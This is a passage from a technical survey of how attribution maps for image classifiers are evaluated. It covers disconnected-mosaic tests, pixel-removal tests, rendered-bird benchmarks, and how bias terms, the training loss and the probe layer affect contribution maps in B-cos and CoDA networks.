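DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", stops the photographs in a mosaic from influencing one another's logits:

1. Each of the four photographs goes through the convolutional layers separately, so no feature combines pixels from two photographs.
2. Each photograph's features go to their own copy of the classification head.
3. The attribution method explains one class logit from one of these heads, but has to produce a map for the whole mosaic.
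4. The localization score is the share of positive attribution on the photograph that belongs to that head.

The other three photographs have no connection to the logit. Disconnecting them rules out their influence more reliably than deleting pixels does, because a grey patch still enters the network and its shape or position can affect the output. It also avoids the dispute about what faithfulness means. The disconnected photographs are not part of the computation, and changing them would not change the logit, so positive attribution to them is wrong on either view. Böhle presents the test as a way to detect provably unfaithful explanations.

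Rao and colleagues placed two photographs of the same class, such as two different goldfinches, in the top-left and bottom-right corners of each mosaic, and photographs of other classes in the other two corners. Only the top-left goldfinch can influence the top-left head, so a method that highlights goldfinch features wherever it finds them will wrongly mark both birds. The ordinary game cannot include this check because the network could legitimately use both goldfinches for its single "goldfinch" logit. In DiFull, the researchers scored only the two corners with the repeated class, which gave 2,000 maps per method from 1,000 mosaics.

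DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull that only partially disconnects the photographs. The convolutional layers process the whole mosaic, but each head pools only the features centered on its own photograph. Features near a border can still contain information from the neighboring photograph, so a narrow strip of that photograph may legitimately receive attribution. The results were very similar to those on DiFull, except that gradient-based methods localized somewhat less well at layers closer to the input, where more pixels from neighboring photographs can influence the features.

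### Who passes and who fails

Integrated gradients and input times gradient scored almost perfectly on DiFull at every depth. The gradient of the logit with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so both methods give that pixel zero attribution. The small losses at deeper layers came from enlarging the maps, which blurs attribution across the borders. At the input, the same methods hardly distinguished between the photographs in the ordinary game. Their near-perfect scores on DiFull therefore reflect the missing connections and don't measure how well the methods divide attribution among the connected pixels.

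Occlusion also did very well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. RISE did not do well because it averages random masks, so a disconnected pixel receives credit whenever it is visible together with pixels that matter. Using 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 gave similar results in a subset of experiments. Part of this failure comes from RISE's zero point, as in the ordinary game. Its positive values are wrong only if readers take them to mean that the pixel supported the class.

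Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than in the ordinary game because it gives each feature map a single weight, which led it to mark both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose one feature map responds to wing bars, with a value of 8 on each goldfinch and 0 on the other two photographs. The top-left head's logit has a gradient of 1 with respect to the top-left value and 0 with respect to the other three. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. Both goldfinches get 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the localization score is 50%. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each value by its own gradient, did not have this problem. In this example, it would give 8 to the top-left goldfinch and 0 to the other.

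Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same failure in a version of VGG16 that they trained on ImageNet. They permanently set some of its connections to zero before training, so it could not use the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. It still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change. They also made two sets of 100 images, with one animal in the part of each image that the network could use and another of the same class in the part it could not.

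For each map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the hidden part by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. An evenly spread map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favor the visible part, but any value above zero is an error. Six of the seven related methods they tested also highlighted the hidden part. The exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature by its own gradient and scored zero. However, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, which wrongly excluded a large area that the network could see.

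### Why contribution maps pass automatically

Rao and colleagues did not test CoDA or B-cos networks on DiFull, but the result follows from the algebra. Call the four photographs x₁ to x₄. The head for the first photograph computes

logit = w(x₁)ᵀx₁

Over the whole mosaic, the row of W(x) for this logit is (w(x₁), 0, 0, 0). The other three photographs have zero weights and so contribute nothing. The map therefore scores 100%, provided the first photograph has at least one positive contribution. Smoothing the map before scoring would lower the score slightly by moving some attribution across the borders.

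The argument holds regardless of alignment, including for B = 1, for a CoDA Net with a low temperature and noisy maps, and for a network with random weights. A contribution map's DiFull score is therefore not evidence for the designers' claim that training makes the map meaningful.

The argument depends on the missing connection, because a region can also lack influence when its effects cancel. A method that depends on how the layers are written may then fail. Rao and colleagues constructed such a case for layer-wise relevance propagation by adding a layer that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. As a simple illustration, suppose the top-left photograph contributes 5 to the logit, one extra unit adds 20 from the previously disconnected photographs, and another subtracts the same 20. The logit is still 5, but a rule that divides it in proportion to positive contributions gives 1 to the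 top-left photograph and 4 to the others, which have no influence.

Contribution maps can fail in a similar way. Subtracting one version of the two-input B-cos unit from the other, as described earlier, gives an output that is always zero but a contribution map of (1.152, −1.152). The gradient is correctly zero for both inputs. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but the example shows that contribution maps pass DiFull because of how that test removes influence. They would not pass every test in which a region is known to be irrelevant.

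### A certificate that works in one direction

A clear failure on DiFull proves that an attribution is wrong, but a pass proves only that the method avoided an error it could have made in this test. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a coarse sanity check, necessary but not sufficient for a good method, and acknowledge that it cannot test attributions within the connected photograph.

Suppose the network recognizes the goldfinch by its wing bar. One map gives the wing bar 90% of the positive attribution and the sky 10%, and another map reverses these numbers. Both score 100% on DiFull, as would a map with random positive numbers on the goldfinch photograph and zeros elsewhere. DiFull therefore can't help someone choose between a contribution map and integrated gradients, since both pass however they rank the pixels inside the photograph.

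The test is still valuable when it is unclear where the evidence lies. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a fixed part of the image, such as a corner with a watermark, needs a method that will not mark a second watermark the network ignored. Many evaluations do not show that a method meets this requirement. The evaluation of *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, measures localization in object boxes and the effect of deleting pixels, but neither measurement includes a region known to have had no influence.

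Judging the ranking inside the permitted region requires knowing which pixels the network uses there. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) know this because they set the network's weights by hand, though they also think their test can disprove faithfulness but not prove it.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses isolation to test a different property, region-faithfulness, which means that the evidence credited to a region comes from that region alone. In an ordinary vision transformer, every patch can use information from every other patch, so the evidence reported for a bird's head may partly come from its wing. The test compares a region's evidence in the full image with its evidence when everything else is removed and when only the region itself is removed.

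The two-input B-cos unit fails this test because removing the second input raises the first input's contribution from 1.8 to 3. DiFull would not detect this failure because it isolates whole photographs, and pixels within the same photograph can still affect one another's weights.

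## What pixel-removal tests show

A pixel-removal test deletes pixels in order of their attribution scores and plots the class score against the share of pixels deleted. It can distinguish two maps that both pass DiFull but disagree about whether the wing bar or the sky mattered. Unlike the grid pointing game, it tests whether a map predicts what happens when the photograph changes. The drawback is that the classifier has to process photographs with missing pixels.

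### Two orders of deletion

If a map is good, removing its top-ranked pixels first should make the class score fall quickly. This tests whether the classifier can do without those pixels. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough on their own. In that case the score should stay level for a long time and collapse only near the end, though it may rise at the start because the lowest-ranked pixels include those that count against the class.

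Böhle and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first when they tested CoDA Nets in 2021, following a procedure from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019). Srinivas and Fleuret had noted that deleting the most important pixels first creates artifacts in the regions that matter most to the classifier, so the score may fall because of the artifacts rather than the missing evidence. Deleting the least important pixels first keeps the main object, such as a bird, intact for most of the test. But many methods can do well early in this test, because they can find pixels the classifier does not need, such as a patch of sky.

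Researchers still use both orders. *Less is More* (2025) measures faithfulness with a deletion score and an insertion score, each the area under a curve. Lower is better for deletion, where important regions disappear, and higher is better for insertion, where they appear one after another. Insertion is close to removing the least important pixels first and reading the curve backward.

### The CoDA results

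Böhle and colleagues ran the test on the same CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks as the grid pointing game and reported the results only as curves. On both datasets, the class probability fell slowly as they removed the pixels with the lowest contributions. In a further experiment, they removed the most important pixels first, and the probability fell faster with the contribution maps than with any other method they tested.

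On CIFAR-10, occlusion did about as well as the contribution maps when the least important pixels were removed first. Böhle and colleagues point out that occlusion has an advantage in this test because it directly estimates the effect of deletion, whereas contribution maps are computed without deleting anything. Matching occlusion is therefore a good result, and better evidence about influence than a high localization score. But occlusion is an imperfect standard because it covers one region at a time, while the test deletes many pixels together.

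They also applied the post-hoc methods to a conventional ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. Only occlusion ranked the ResNet's pixels about as well as the contribution maps ranked the CoDA Net's. This comparison is weaker because the two networks may react differently to missing pixels.

### When localization and removal disagree

Training CoDA Nets with a penalty on the entries of W(x) made their maps sharper. Localization on CIFAR-10 improved as the strength of the penalty, λ, rose. The removal curves also improved at λ = 0.01 and 0.05, but Böhle and colleagues found that stronger penalties made the predictions brittle when pixels were removed.

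One possible explanation is that the penalty shrinks the entries of W(x), so most pixels contribute little, but does not limit how much those pixels affect the weights on other pixels. A network could concentrate its contributions on the horse and still use the grass to calculate the horse's weights. Its map would localize well, but deleting the grass would change the prediction. The hand-built Dynamic Alignment Unit described earlier had this property in an extreme form.

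Alternatively, a strong penalty may make the network less stable under any deletion, regardless of the ranking. Running occlusion on the same networks would help decide between these explanations. If only the contribution map's curve got worse as λ rose, the cause would be the map, but if occlusion's curve also got worse, the cause would more likely be the network.

A localization score cannot replace a pixel-removal test, because choosing λ by localization alone would produce a network whose explanation map is worse at showing which pixels the network can do without. Raising the temperature T, however, improved results on both tests, which fits the designers' view that alignment pressure does more than make the maps look cleaner.

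### Removal tests on B-cos networks

The headline results for B-cos convolutional networks, such as DenseNet-121's score of 92.1% and its lead over integrated gradients, come only from the grid pointing game. The main experiments that Böhle and colleagues published with these results in 2023 include no pixel-removal curves.

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, from the same year, does report removal tests. Böhle and colleagues built nine B-cos transformers, combining three sizes with three depths of a B-cos DenseNet that processes the image first. For each network, they took the 250 photographs it classified correctly with the most confidence. They set up to 25% of the pixels to zero, once starting with those ranked most important and once with those ranked least important, and measured the area between the two resulting confidence curves. A larger area means the map better separates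 important from unimportant pixels. On average, the area for the contribution maps was 1.99 times that for the best post-hoc method on the same networks.

The best post-hoc method, Attention Rollout, gives the same map for every class. It could come second because an ImageNet photograph usually has one main object, and a map that highlights the object ranks the pixels reasonably well for the correct class. The removal test is therefore a weak measure of whether a map is specific to its class, which is the main thing the grid game measures. It also doesn't test the middle half of the ranking, because it deletes only the top and bottom quarters.

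The area was also larger than for post-hoc methods on conventional transformers. Böhle and colleagues advise caution about this result, because it could reflect a difference in the networks' stability. They had noticed that confident predictions are more stable when pixels are deleted, and chose the most confident photographs to test each network under favorable conditions. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) object that these photographs may not represent the rest.

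### Photographs with holes

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph with a quarter of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. The class score may fall because the removed pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the gap itself changes the classifier's output. Böhle and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods such as LIME and RISE for this problem, but it affects their own removal tests too. If anything, such tests favor occlusion, because its scores already include the effect of a gap on the classifier's output.

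Hesse and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a network loses because the hole left by a deleted patch is unfamiliar. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage. A conventional ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on photographs with a patch missing, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop shrank from 34 points to 23, so about a third of the original drop may have come from the unfamiliar hole. The extra training may also have taught the network to rely less on any single patch, which could explain part of that third.

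One response is to retrain, as in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. Researchers train a new network at each level of deletion, so it learns from images with missing pixels. But each attribution method then gets its own networks, and none of them is the network that the maps were meant to explain. If the original classifier used a bird's beak, a retrained one can use the wing bar instead and lose no accuracy, even though the map correctly highlighted the beak.

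ROAR has a second problem, which Hesse and colleagues call class information leakage. If a map traces a goldfinch precisely, removing the pixels it marks leaves a goldfinch-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognize the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which gives the precise map a poor ROAR score.

Rong and colleagues (2022) addressed leakage with ROAD, which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise. This makes the outline of the removed region hard to detect and requires no retraining. Other researchers have filled the region with plausible content from a generative model. The result then depends partly on what the model generates, which may include new features such as a bird's wing bar.

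One can also train the network once on images with pixels deleted at random, independently of any attribution map. Missing pixels are then familiar inputs, the shape of the deleted regions carries no information about the class, and every attribution method can explain the same network. Hesse and colleagues did this in both benchmarks described below.

### Which value counts as empty

All removal tests have to replace a deleted pixel with some value. In the usual three-channel encoding, setting a pixel to zero turns it black. In the six-channel encoding, black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and six zeros represent no color. During a CoDA Net's training, the closest thing to such a pixel is the zero padding its layers add around the edges.

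For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 takes two neighboring pixels as input, one from a black sheep and one from white snow. Its weights match the black pixel and are zero for the snow. The unit outputs 1.22, and the contribution map assigns all of it to the sheep pixel. The table shows the output when either pixel is replaced with each of four fills.

| Fill | Output after deleting the snow | Output after deleting the sheep |
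|---|---|---|
| Six zeros | 1.73 | 0 |
| Black | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Medium grey | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| White | 1.22 | 0 |

Black fill leaves the sheep unchanged, so a test that uses it would make the sheep appear irrelevant. Filling with six zeros does remove the sheep, but it has the same side effect as in the earlier two-input unit. Deleting the snow raises the output from 1.22 to 1.73, even though the snow contributed nothing.

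In a test that deletes the least important pixels first, such a rise in confidence looks like evidence of a good map. Böhle and colleagues replaced each deleted pixel with six zeros in their transformer tests, so some of the confidence that survived deletion may come from the fill. Comparisons between methods on the same network are safer because the fill is the same, but the methods delete different pixels, so they may not benefit equally from it.

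ROAD's fill has an advantage for B-cos networks because a weighted average of valid six-channel colors is itself a valid color. If the noise is added before the encoding, the network would at least receive pixels encoded like those it was trained on.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids leaving holes in images by using computer-rendered birds. The dataset has 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. To remove a beak, the researchers render the same scene without it. The new image shows whatever was behind the beak, so there are no missing pixels to fill.

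They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so the network had already trained on birds with missing parts before the test. A bird without a beak may fit several species, and the network learned to accept all of them.

The main faithfulness test removes each of the five parts in turn and records how far the logit falls. It then calculates the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total score for each part. Hesse and colleagues rescale the result so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no relationship. A separate test checks whether maps are class-specific. It uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether each species' map gives higher scores to the two parts that species shares. Guessing would score 0.5 here too.

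| Network | Explanation | Removing one part | Class-specific parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Contribution map | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | Input times gradient | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 |
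| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Vision Transformer | RISE | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BagNet | Its own map | 0.76 | 0.99 |

On part removal, the B-cos map scored higher than every post-hoc method applied to the conventional ResNet-50. Training that network a second time changed the score of integrated gradients by only about 0.02, so the gap of 0.10 is probably real. However, the map's score of 0.69 corresponds to a rank correlation of just 0.38, which means it gets the order of the five parts roughly right, but with many mistakes.

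The architecture mattered as much as the B-cos design. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on VGG16 and RISE scored 0.79 on the transformer, both higher than the B-cos map. The benchmark did not test post-hoc methods on the B-cos network, so its results do not show how much of the B-cos map's score is due to the map and how much to the network.

The class-specific scores on *FunnyBirds* are harder to reconcile with the grid pointing game results. Contribution maps beat integrated gradients on a conventional ResNet-50 by 63 points in the grid game, but lost to them on *FunnyBirds*, 0.89 to 0.98. The grid game tests whether a map picks out one photograph among nine, while *FunnyBirds* tests whether it picks out the right parts of a single bird. Success at the first task evidently does not guarantee success at the second, which requires the fine detail that makes contribution maps attractive.

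Two further checks delete or keep whole groups of parts. Removing the parts that the B-cos map marked as important changed the network's prediction in 94% of cases, compared with 88% for integrated gradients on the conventional network. Keeping only the important parts preserved the prediction in 88% of cases for B-cos and 94% for integrated gradients. Each map did better on one check, much as one would expect from Shanklin and colleagues' analysis.

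The B-cos network also relied more on the background than the conventional ResNet-50 did. Removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's logit by 5% or more in 13% of cases, but practically never did so for the ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues call this surprising. They also warn that drawn birds lack some of the difficulties of natural photographs.

### Familiar deletions on real photographs

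The 2024 benchmark applies the same idea to ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues divide each photograph into 16 square patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They add up the map's scores in each patch and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops. A correlation of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the logit drops, and 0 means no relationship. They average the correlation over the whole ImageNet evaluation set, so the result does not depend on selecting confident predictions.

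Before the test, each network trained for 30 more epochs with one random patch missing from half of the images. This matched the test exactly, since the network also received each test image either whole or with one patch missing. The extra training changed the conventional ResNet-50 only slightly. The probability it gave to the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG16.

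The table compares this test with two older ones on the conventional ResNet-50. The test in the first column removes patches one after another until none are left. The test in the second removes one patch at a time, but the network has not been trained on images with deleted patches. Higher scores are better in every column, but the first column uses a different scale.

| Explanation | Cumulative deletion | One patch, unfamiliar | One patch, familiar |
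|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Input times gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, contribution map | – | – | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33, its own map | – | – | 0.797 |

Grad-CAM scored highest when the network had not trained on images with deleted pixels. After the network trained on such images, Grad-CAM's score fell by about a third, and integrated gradients with a random baseline overtook it. The objection that deletions are unfamiliar to the network therefore matters in practice, because this unfamiliarity can change which method scores highest.

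Cumulative deletion has another weakness that matters for dynamic-linear networks. The standard procedure calculates the map once, on the intact photograph, and uses it throughout. But W(x) describes only that photograph, and by the halfway point the network is applying a very different matrix. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated a conventional ResNet-50's maps after every step, input times gradient and integrated gradients rose from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Contribution maps might benefit in the same way, so deleting one patch at a time is the fairer test for them.

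With familiar deletions, the B-cos map scored 0.314, higher than all the post-hoc methods on the conventional ResNet-50. This test, which changes the photograph, independently supports the designers' claim. But the map beat the best post-hoc method by only 0.06, and a correlation of 0.31 means that it only roughly indicates which sixteenth of the photograph matters most. The test does not measure detail within a patch. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

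The comparison again involves two different networks. Removing batch normalization from a conventional ResNet-50 improved the score of every method tested, and removing the biases as well improved almost all the scores further. B-cos networks also have no biases, so their lead may not come entirely from alignment pressure.

Two details make the B-cos score less certain. Hesse and colleagues filled deleted patches with zeros but do not state how they encoded these for the six-channel network. Replacing the zeros with random values or a blurred image hardly changed their overall ranking of methods, so the encoding may have little effect. The extra training also helped the B-cos network less than the conventional one. Deleting the most damaging patch lowered the B-cos network's accuracy by 42 points before the training and 38 after, compared with 34 and 23 for the conventional network. The B-cos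 network may depend more on single regions, or it may not have fully adapted to deleted patches, in which case its score of 0.314 partly measures its reaction to them.

BagNet's score of 0.797 shows that the test does not limit every map to a score between 0.2 and 0.3. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, examines small squares of the photograph separately, here 33 by 33 pixels, and adds up the evidence from each. Like a B-cos network, it splits its output into contributions from parts of the image. But deleting one part of the photograph does not affect BagNet's evidence from distant squares, whereas in a B-cos network it can change the weights everywhere. After the extra training, BagNet classified 68.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the B-cos ResNet-50, partly because it cannot relate features in distant squares, such as a bird's beak and a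 wing bar on its other side.

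## How biases, training loss and downsampling change the map

When Hesse and colleagues removed the bias terms from a conventional ResNet-50, almost every attribution method they tested became better at predicting the effect of deleting a patch, though the methods themselves were unchanged. Contribution maps also depend on such details of the network. A map that leaves out part of the logit can look convincing, and even one that includes all of it can mislead the reader.

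### Evidence that belongs to no pixel

With biases, the output of a dynamic-linear network has the same form as that of a ReLU network:

output = W(x)x + b(x)

where b(x) collects everything the biases contribute to each logit. It varies with the photograph because later layers multiply the earlier biases by weights that depend on the photograph. The contribution map still shows W(x)x correctly, but its entries no longer sum to the logit.

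The biases, which the map leaves out, can account for most of the network's preference for one class over another. Suppose the pixels of a photograph contribute 4.5 to the logit for "cat" and the biases add 2.5, for a total of 7. For "dog", the pixels contribute 4 and the biases add 1, for a total of 5. The network prefers "cat" by 2, and 1.5 of that lead, or 75%, comes from the biases. Someone who compared the two maps would see only the remaining 0.5.

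Böhle and colleagues measured this share for the two highest-scoring classes on the CIFAR-10 test images, using ResNet-20 networks with different types of normalization layer. These layers subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a learned factor and add a learned bias. They differ in which values they use to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

| Normalization | Mean and standard deviation calculated over | Role of the biases in the gap between the top two classes |
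|---|---|---|
| Batch | One channel, all positions, many images | Most of the gap |
| Instance | One channel, all positions, one image | Most of the gap |
| Layer | All channels and positions, one image | Not decisive |
| Position | All channels at one position | Seemed to favor the second class |

With batch or instance normalization, the maps therefore leave out most of why the network preferred its first choice to its second. With position normalization, they overstate the first choice's lead over the second. Alignment pressure prevents neither problem because it affects the weights, not the biases. The layer normalization result shows that an incomplete map can still be a good guide, but readers have to compare its sum with the logit to tell.

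### Removing the biases

In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed extending the explanation to include the biases. Böhle and colleagues instead removed the biases from their convolutional networks.

Setting the learned bias to zero is enough for most normalization layers. They also subtract a mean, but they calculate it from the photograph, so the subtraction is a linear operation on the photograph's features and W(x) can include it. Batch normalization needs a second change because after training it subtracts a stored mean from the training data, which acts as another bias.

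If a feature has the value 4, the stored mean is 3, the standard deviation and the learned factor are both 2, and the learned bias is 1, the layer outputs 2 × (4 − 3)/2 + 1 = 2. The feature contributes 4, and the mean and bias together contribute −2. The bias-free version only divides and multiplies, so it outputs 4, all from the feature.

Böhle and colleagues state that biases improve accuracy only slightly, but the effect varied between networks in their ImageNet results. Conventional networks lost between 0.8 percentage points (VGG-11) and 7.3 points (ResNet-101) when trained without biases. The B-cos ResNet-101, which also has no biases, was only 1.1 points behind the conventional network with biases.

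Arya and colleagues show that a conventional network is already equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases. To convert one, they therefore had to make two separate changes, removing the biases and raising the exponent B, and then train the network further so that its weights could adapt.

In B-cos transformers, the learned position vectors remain a source of bias. With X for the image tokens and E for these vectors, the output is

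W(X + E)X + W(X + E)E

and the map shows only the first term. Böhle and colleagues found that these position vectors did not make the maps harder to interpret. But a good localization score cannot show how much is missing, because it counts only the attribution that is in the map. Subtracting the map's sum from the logit would give the missing amount for any photograph.

### Image edges as a substitute for biases

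*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* says the aim of removing b(x) is to ensure that W(x) alone contains the full information about the model's computations. However, a network without b(x) can still obtain something very similar to it from the image. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their bias-free networks had learned to use the edges of the image in this way. Every image has edges, so they can supply nearly the same amount of evidence each time.

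In these networks, every class received large positive contributions from the edges or corners. The networks then seemed to use the object in the photograph to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. A simplified example with three classes shows what this does to the maps for a goldfinch photograph:

| Class | Contribution of the edge | Contribution of the bird | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 10 | 0 | 10 |
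| Bus | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Teapot | 10 | −15 | −5 |

The network gets the answer right because the bird rules out "bus" and "teapot", but all the evidence in the map for "goldfinch" is on the edge. Although the map is complete and its numbers are all correct, a reader who looked only at this map would conclude that the network had ignored the bird.

Böhle and colleagues suspect that the training loss causes this. Binary cross-entropy rewards a strongly negative logit for every wrong class, and each ImageNet photograph has 999 wrong classes. They had tried to limit this incentive by adding a fixed offset, log(1/(C − 1)) for C classes, to every logit. With this offset, a network output of zero already gives a probability of 1/C, or 0.1% on ImageNet, so the loss for each wrong class is tiny.

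The losses for the 999 wrong classes are each tiny, but they add up to about 1, compared with 6.9 for the correct class at the same starting point. Training can therefore still reduce the loss by pushing the wrong logits below zero. Networks with normalization layers still tended to rely on negative evidence, especially when there were many classes.

### Correcting the explanation or the model

One remedy subtracts the average logit over all classes from each logit, without changing the network. In a dynamic-linear network, this also subtracts the average class map from each class map. In the goldfinch example, the edge contributes 10 and the bird −10 when averaged over all classes, so the corrected map for "goldfinch" has 0 on the edge and 10 on the bird.

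The three logits in this example average zero, so the correction leaves the goldfinch logit at 10. Two maps now sum to exactly 10, one with all the evidence on the edge and one with all of it on the bird. The first explains how the network reached the raw logit, and the second explains why that logit is higher than the average. People who ask why the network chose "goldfinch" usually want the second.

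Böhle and colleagues compared both maps for a ResNet-18. The original maps highlighted the top edge of the photographs, while the corrected maps were specific to the objects. The network still used evidence from the edge, but the correction removed that evidence from the maps because it was common to all classes.

They preferred the other remedy, which changes the target encoding, the values that the network is trained to match. The usual target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They replaced each 0 with 1/C. A network output of zero then exactly matches the target for a wrong class, and lowering the logit further increases the loss.

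In principle, a network could still add 10 from the edge to every class, as long as the bird subtracted exactly 10 from each wrong class. That is harder than overshooting, because the loss now penalizes any error. After retraining with the new targets, the ResNet-18 produced maps concentrated on the objects.

Mean correction can be applied to a network already in use because it changes the explanation, whereas the new target encoding changes the model. The clearer maps from the new encoding therefore describe a different model, one that uses the object as positive evidence, and do not show that the earlier maps were wrong. Böhle and colleagues used the new encoding for their ImageNet experiments, so the high grid scores of those networks also depend on it.

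### One backbone, two classifiers

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the training loss. They froze a trained backbone, which makes up almost the entire network and turns a photograph into features, and trained only a new final classifier, called a probe. One probe used binary cross-entropy and the other ordinary cross-entropy, the more common choice.

Ordinary cross-entropy converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits. The logits 10, −5 and −5 therefore give the same probabilities, and the same loss, as 110, 95 and 95. Binary cross-entropy scores each class separately. If only the first class is correct, it would penalize the second set heavily, because a logit of 95 means near certainty that a wrong class is present.

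Adding the same vector to the weights of every class in a probe trained with ordinary cross-entropy therefore changes the maps without changing any prediction. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent probes and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the same class, bighorn sheep, with each. The localization scores were 65.7% and 11.9%.

For contribution maps, subtracting the average class map would remove this difference completely, because the added vector changes every class's map by the same amount. Without that correction, the map exactly accounts for the raw logit, but the raw logit is partly arbitrary because it may include a large amount that is shared by all logits and doesn't affect the prediction.

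The effect was also large in ordinary training. The table shows average scores on 3 by 3 mosaics for ResNet-50 backbones trained with class labels. A map spread evenly over the mosaic would score 11%.

| Backbone | Explanation | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Contribution map | 15% | 87% |
| B-cos | Integrated gradients | 24% | 86% |
| B-cos | Input times gradient | 15% | 65% |
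| B-cos | Grad-CAM | 14% | 72% |
| Conventional | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9% | 32% |
| Conventional | Integrated gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Conventional | Input times gradient | 10% | 18% |
| Conventional | Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |

Accuracy hardly depended on the loss. It was 72.4% and 73.7% for the B-cos network and 75.5% and 75.6% for the conventional one.

Gairola and colleagues found similar gains on backbones trained without class labels. Layer-wise relevance propagation improved from 52% to 92% on a conventional backbone trained with DINO, one of three such methods they used. With CLIP, which learns from photographs and their captions, it improved from 19% to 51%. Contribution maps gained 28 to 37 points on B-cos ResNet-50 backbones trained without labels. On B-cos transformers, they gained 20 to 33 points without labels and 23.5 points with them. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM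 and input times gradient, which did not improve consistently on conventional backbones.

Each model's mosaics contained the photographs it classified most confidently, so the two probes may not have received the same ones. That could explain some of the 72-point difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### What the probes mean for localization scores

A localization score evidently describes an explanation method together with the trained network it is applied to. Contribution maps calculated in the same way from the same B-cos backbone scored 15% with one probe and 87% with the other. Both maps were complete, because Gairola and colleagues removed the biases from probes on B-cos backbones.

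The choice of loss can also change which method scores best. On the B-cos network, integrated gradients scored 9 points higher than the contribution map with the cross-entropy probe, but the two scored almost the same with binary cross-entropy. In the 2023 study, the contribution map scored 33 points higher than integrated gradients on a B-cos ResNet-50. The two studies trained their networks differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the contribution map clearly does not always lead by that much.

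Comparisons between B-cos and conventional networks also depend on the loss. With binary cross-entropy, the contribution map on the B-cos network scored 59 points higher than integrated gradients on the conventional network. With ordinary cross-entropy, the difference was one point. The architecture therefore did not produce the B-cos advantage alone, and neither did the loss, since the conventional network gained much less from the change to binary cross-entropy. This result does not contradict the original account of B-cos, which relies on both, because the architecture was always intended for binary cross-entropy.

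Gairola and colleagues also deleted the least important pixels first. On B-cos backbones, predictions were more stable in most cases when the probes were trained with binary cross-entropy. On conventional backbones, only layer-wise relevance propagation showed a consistent improvement, and results for the other methods were mixed. Binary cross-entropy therefore helps less consistently on removal tests than on the grid.

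A more complex probe can improve localization further. Features learned without class labels may not separate the classes well enough for a single linear layer, so Gairola and colleagues also trained probes with two or three B-cos layers. The table shows results for integrated gradients on conventional backbones, with binary cross-entropy throughout. MoCo v2 and BYOL are the other two methods that train without labels.

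| Backbone training | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Localization, linear probe | Localization, three B-cos layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

Conventional multi-layer probes also raised accuracy on ImageNet, but they did not consistently improve grid localization and in several cases reduced it. Gairola and colleagues attribute the difference between these and B-cos probes to alignment pressure in the B-cos layers, which they think helps a probe pick out features of the object and rely less on the background. A part of the network with about 10% of its parameters had a large effect on maps that are supposed to explain the whole network.

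### Grid patterns from downsampling

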